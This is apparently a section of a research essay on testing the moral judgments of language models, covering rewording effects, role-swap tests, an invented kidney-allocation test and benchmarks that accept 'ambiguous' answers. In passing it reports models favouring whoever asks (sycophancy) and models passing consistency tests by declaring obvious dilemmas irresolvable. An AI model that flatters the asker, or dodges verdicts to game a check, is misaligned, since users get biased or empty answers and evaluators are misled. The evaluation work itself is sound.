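If a model's verdict depends on whether it reads about patient A or patient B first, it isn't based on the strength of their claims. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how common this kind of instability is, using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole". One model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story without the forum's jargon, in the first or third person, changed 24.3%.

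Models also give different verdicts on the same post when nothing has changed. On average, 8.3% of posts got more than one verdict over three identical runs, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of trivial edits as mostly noise. But this comparison overstates the noise. A post counts towards the 8.3% if any of the three runs differed, while the 7.5% for trivial edits comes from comparing a single new verdict with the usual one, a method that would give a lower figure for noise. For GPT-4.1, the figure for trivial edits was higher even without this correction (7.3%, against 3.9% for identical runs). Trivial edits probably have a small effect of their own.

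The verdict that no one was at fault was the least stable. It changed in 54% of cases, compared with 9% for the verdict that the other person was at fault. One passage of the paper gives 30% instead of 54%, which is still far higher than 9%. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him.

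This fragility has at least two possible explanations. The quarrel may be close enough that a small change alters the verdict, or the models may have had no real grounds for blaming nobody. Rewording alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Changing how the question is asked affects verdicts even more than changing how the story is told. Using 100 unaltered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for an explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8% of verdicts. Giving the model only the post, with no instructions or list of possible verdicts, changed 55%. About a fifth of these free-form replies gave no verdict, and the share blaming the poster fell from 38% to 9%. (Another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time.) So a multiple-choice test may be a poor guide to how a chatbot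 answers its users.

A rewording can also change the question. Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios, with three versions of each for each of three ethical theories, and gave all 36 prompts to three models. In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child says he is at the shops. One version criticises the child for lying, while another criticises telling the truth. A model that sympathises with both criticisms isn't necessarily confused. The 78% contradiction rate mentioned earlier is seven out of nine comparisons, all about this scenario under one theory. Across all the scenarios and theories, the paper's tables imply 19 contradictions in 108 comparisons, or about 18%.

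Developers can also train a model to be more stable without improving it much in other ways. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a small model for good arguments. Its answers then changed less when they reversed the options, but it still told both sides of a quarrel that they weren't in the wrong 44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%.

### Telling the story from the other side

In a role-swap test, A's mother describes the kidney case and asks the model who should get the kidney, then B's husband does the same. A model that chooses A for the mother and B for the husband is favouring whoever is asking. The sycophancy studies described earlier used this method on quarrels posted on forums.

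The test is misleading if the two accounts contain different facts. A's mother might not mention that B has dependants, for example. A safer test uses one neutral description and changes only the last line, such as to "I'm A's mother. What should the hospital do?"

A model can also pass a consistency test by never taking sides. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four example answers in the original model's prompt instead of training it. Its rate of clearing both sides fell from 45.3% to 26.8%, and it almost stopped changing its verdict when the options were reversed. By those measures, the examples worked better than the training. But on 587 scenarios where the right action was supposed to be obvious, the original model called five irresolvable without the examples and 32 with them, while the trained model called three irresolvable. The quarrels and the obvious scenarios came from different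 datasets, so the new no-answer claims may not explain the improvement on quarrels. But a consistency test alone would have missed them.

### Adding a third course of action

Some questions seem unanswerable because the person asking has left out an option. Suppose B's brother turns out to be a willing and compatible donor. He can give a kidney to B, and the hospital can give A the kidney it already has. Anyone who had said there was no right answer about what to do would have been mistaken. They might still be correct that neither patient has the stronger claim, but that would no longer matter.

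*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MoralAltDataset, a set of 307 dilemmas for studying such options. Of these, 156 are based on film plots and 151 are about decisions that an AI system might face. Each starts with two options. The researchers added a compromise, which keeps something of both aims, and a "reframed" option, which brings in a new principle, a neglected person or a different timescale. Five people and 15 models judged every dilemma.

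People chose one of the new options about 61% of the time. It made little difference whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. The models chose the new options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. GPT-5 and the human writers worked on different dilemmas, which might explain some of this gap, but we would then expect a similar gap in people's choices. The models may be biased towards GPT-5's writing style. The instructions also emphasised ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the new options.

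A model could therefore do well on the test by favoring compromises, even if its judgment is poor. One remedy is to include some compromises that don't work, such as waiting for a second kidney when both patients would probably die before it arrived. A sensible model should reject these and go back to the original choice.

An extra option can also change how people see the first two. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment on the trolley problem in which people became much less willing to divert the trolley once they could sacrifice themselves instead. So a model isn't necessarily making a mistake if it changes its verdict on the original pair after seeing a third option.

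### Six versions of the kidney case

The small-improvement test is the only one of these methods designed to check whether a claimed tie is exact. Nobody seems to have published a version for language models, but it would be easy to run. We could ask a model whose claim to the kidney is stronger, and let it answer "A's", "B's", "neither" or "I can't tell". (Asking who should *get* the kidney would be less informative, because many people would flip a coin rather than let a tiny advantage decide.) The model would see each of these versions 20 times, always in a new conversation:

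1. The original case, in which A is younger and B has two dependants.
2. The same case in different words, with B described first.
3. The original case, but A would live a month longer with the kidney.
4. The original case, but B would live a month longer with the kidney.
5. Two patients exactly like A, except that the first would live a month longer with the kidney.
6. A case in which A is younger and also has the two dependants, while B has none.

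| Version | Clear preference for A | Exact tie | Parity | Random wavering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | A | Neither | Neither | Varies |
| 2. Reworded | A | Neither | Neither | Varies |
| 3. Extra month for A | A | A | Neither | Varies |
| 4. Extra month for B | A | B | Neither | Varies |
| 5. Two patients like A | First patient | First patient | First patient | Varies |
| 6. A ahead on both | A | A | A | Varies |

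The first pattern would show that the model has a stable view in favour of A, though not that the view is correct. If the model switched to B only in version 4, its preference for A would be worth less than a month of life.

The second pattern would suggest that the model treats the claims as exactly equal. That would be suspicious, because age and dependants are unlikely to balance so precisely. The model may just be choosing whichever patient is described more favourably. We could check by replacing the extra month with a fact that shouldn't matter, such as that A sings well. If the model still chose A, the apparent tie would be an artifact of the descriptions.

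We would expect the third pattern from a model that regards the patients as on a par. Version 5 shows that the model doesn't regard a month as too short to count, and version 6 shows that it is willing to choose. But vagueness and incomparability would produce the same pattern, and so would ignorance if the model answers "neither" when it can't tell. Asking whether a coin flip is acceptable wouldn't settle which explanation is right. Chang thinks that parity rules out picking arbitrarily, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* denies that this holds for all hard choices.

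If the answers to a single version keep changing, the model has no settled view, and we can't conclude anything about the patients. We would need to look at all 20 answers, because the most common answer to each version could match any of the other columns by chance.

Versions 5 and 6 also help detect a model that says "neither" out of habit. Suppose a model ignores the details and answers "neither" 80% of the time, choosing each patient 10% of the time. If we ran each version once, its answers to the first four would match the parity pattern 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power), but its answers to all six would match only 0.4% of the time.

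We can't learn much about other moral questions from one kidney case. A serious test would need cases about promises, family duties, work and so on, each in several versions, since a model may have learned the right pattern only for patients.

### Benchmarks that accept "ambiguous" as an answer

There doesn't seem to be a benchmark that directly scores whether a model is right to say that a moral question has no right answer. The closest is *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which uses 345 high-stakes dilemmas in areas such as medicine, business and journalism. Each dilemma comes with 11 descriptions of a character's values, and the model has to say whether that character would find an action acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". The correct answer is "ambiguous" when the character endorses the considerations on both sides equally, and "yes" or "no" when the character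 sees the force of both sides but gives priority to one.

Here are the results for five of the 14 models:

| Model | Correct when the character is torn | Correct when the character gives one side priority |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 54% |
| Mistral 123B | 63% | 85% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1 did worse on the torn characters than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Two people who tried 50 of the dilemmas got 92.8% of all their answers right. Llama 3.1 8B did better than GPT-5 on the torn characters, but it was barely better at recognising when a character wasn't torn than at recognising when one was. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

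The models' written reasoning sometimes showed doubt that their answers did not. In one dilemma, a bank employee called Carole will lose her job unless someone debits a customer's account without consent. Qwen3 32B wrote that the character might refuse on principle or see the debit as a necessary evil, and then answered "no".

Lee and colleagues have a reliable answer key because they wrote the characters to be torn or not. But the key covers only the characters' values, so a model could get every answer right and still tell users that nobody can say whether cruelty is wrong. Caring equally about two values also doesn't make every conflict between them a tie. Someone who values honesty and kindness equally could be quite sure that telling a small lie to prevent a suicide is fine.

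MoralChoice, the older set of ambiguous and unambiguous scenarios, offers only two actions per scenario, so a model can't say that neither is right. Its clear cases are also very easy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives the examples of a lifeguard who can rescue a struggling swimmer or ignore them, and a surgeon who can follow procedures or "make a critical mistake". A model could recognise such cases just by noticing that one option is absurd. Clear cases are harder and more useful when they sound like dilemmas, as with the engineer whose kind manager signs off fire-safety inspections without doing them.

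### Grading the reasoning

Another approach is to focus more on grading a model's reasoning than its verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer and 27 graded the quality of the reasoning. Only 10 checked whether a verdict was within a reasonable range, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. A model needs this last ability to identify ties correctly, because a case that is missing a fact can easily look tied.

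Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, researchers should stop looking for moral ground truth and instead test whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This is sensible advice for testing most moral replies, but it rests partly on the claim that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer. Inferring this from disagreement needs further support, for the reasons Dworkin gave. Their standard also can't be used to determine whether a no-answer claim is true. In the kidney case, "A", "B" and "neither" might all be reasonable answers, but at most one of them is correct.

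*MoReBench* uses 23,018 criteria written by experts to grade reasoning on 1,000 scenarios. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models satisfied 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. The lower score is worrying because concluding that a moral question has no right answer takes a step of logic. A model can list every relevant consideration and then wrongly conclude that they balance. A rubric that gives most of its points for mentioning considerations would still score that reply highly.

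Testers can also do some of the model's reasoning for it by how they write a case. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) divides moral reasoning into five steps: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and noticing what information is missing. MINT Lab reports that language models generally did better than non-experts on published cases. On new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several did significantly worse. A neat paragraph with one consideration on each side also encourages a model to call the question balanced. Testers should therefore hide some clear cases in long, untidy messages like the ones users send.

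It would be a mistake to grade a model's reasons by how closely they match people's, because people differ from one another almost as much as they differ from models. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik compared the principles that people and models gave for calling an action wrong, scoring overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (the same principles). The overlap was 0.35 between people and models and 0.42 among people.

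### Labelling a test set without choosing a moral theory

All of these tests work better with a set of questions that people have already labelled clear, contested or tied. If the labellers applied their favourite moral theory, the test would measure whether a model shares that theory. There are at least three ways to reduce this problem.

One way to identify clear cases is to look for *agreement between rival theories*. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist could each judge every question independently. If they all reach the same verdict, the question is a good candidate for a clear case. But someone has to choose the theories. A strict Kantian might forbid the comforting lie to the woman with dementia, and including enough strict views would leave very few clear cases. Excluding them is itself a moral judgment. The theories also aren't fully independent, since philosophers often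 revise them to fit the same intuitions. And disagreement between the theories shows at most that a question is contested, because each theory might still imply that the question has an answer.

*One test is whether judgments survive deliberation.* Two separate panels, like the one imagined earlier, could each deliberate for a weekend, give their verdicts, and answer again a month later. A question would be labeled clear only if nearly everyone on both panels gave the same answer both times, and contested if both panels remained divided. This would filter out careless answers and disagreements caused by missing facts. But two panels from the same society share its prejudices. In 1958, panels of Americans might well have agreed, before and after deliberating, that interracial marriage was wrong. Recruiting people from different countries and backgrounds would help, though it would also make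 some clear cases look contested.

*Written reasons for the label "tied".* A labeller who thinks a question has no right answer would have to explain why the considerations don't settle it and what change would. A second labeller would then try to break the tie. For the parent with one concert ticket, the first labeller could say that the children have equal claims to it, and the second would look for a difference between them.

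One objection to requiring written reasons is that articulate people can produce them for almost anything. Another problem arises if only the label "tied" requires a reason. Tired labellers will avoid it, and models that correctly identify ties will appear to say too often that a question has no right answer. Every label should therefore require a written reason. Philosophers such as Dorr and colleagues, who think that almost every comparison has an answer, would still reject many of the "tied" labels, although they could accept those based on symmetry.

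Many questions, probably including the original kidney case, won't get a secure label from any of these methods. Marking a model right or wrong for saying that such a question has no right answer would be misleading. Testers can still check whether the model describes public opinion accurately, answers consistently and admits that it is unsure. They can score no-answer claims only on questions with secure labels, counting how often the model says that a clear case has no right answer and how often it insists on one answer to a tie.

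The test needs many clear cases. If a model makes no false no-answer claims on 100 of them, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If only 2% of users' questions were indeterminate, that rate would make most of its no-answer claims false, for the base-rate reason given earlier. The test also needs fresh questions, because a model that has seen the cases in training may remember the labels. Of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 96% used fixed sets of cases.
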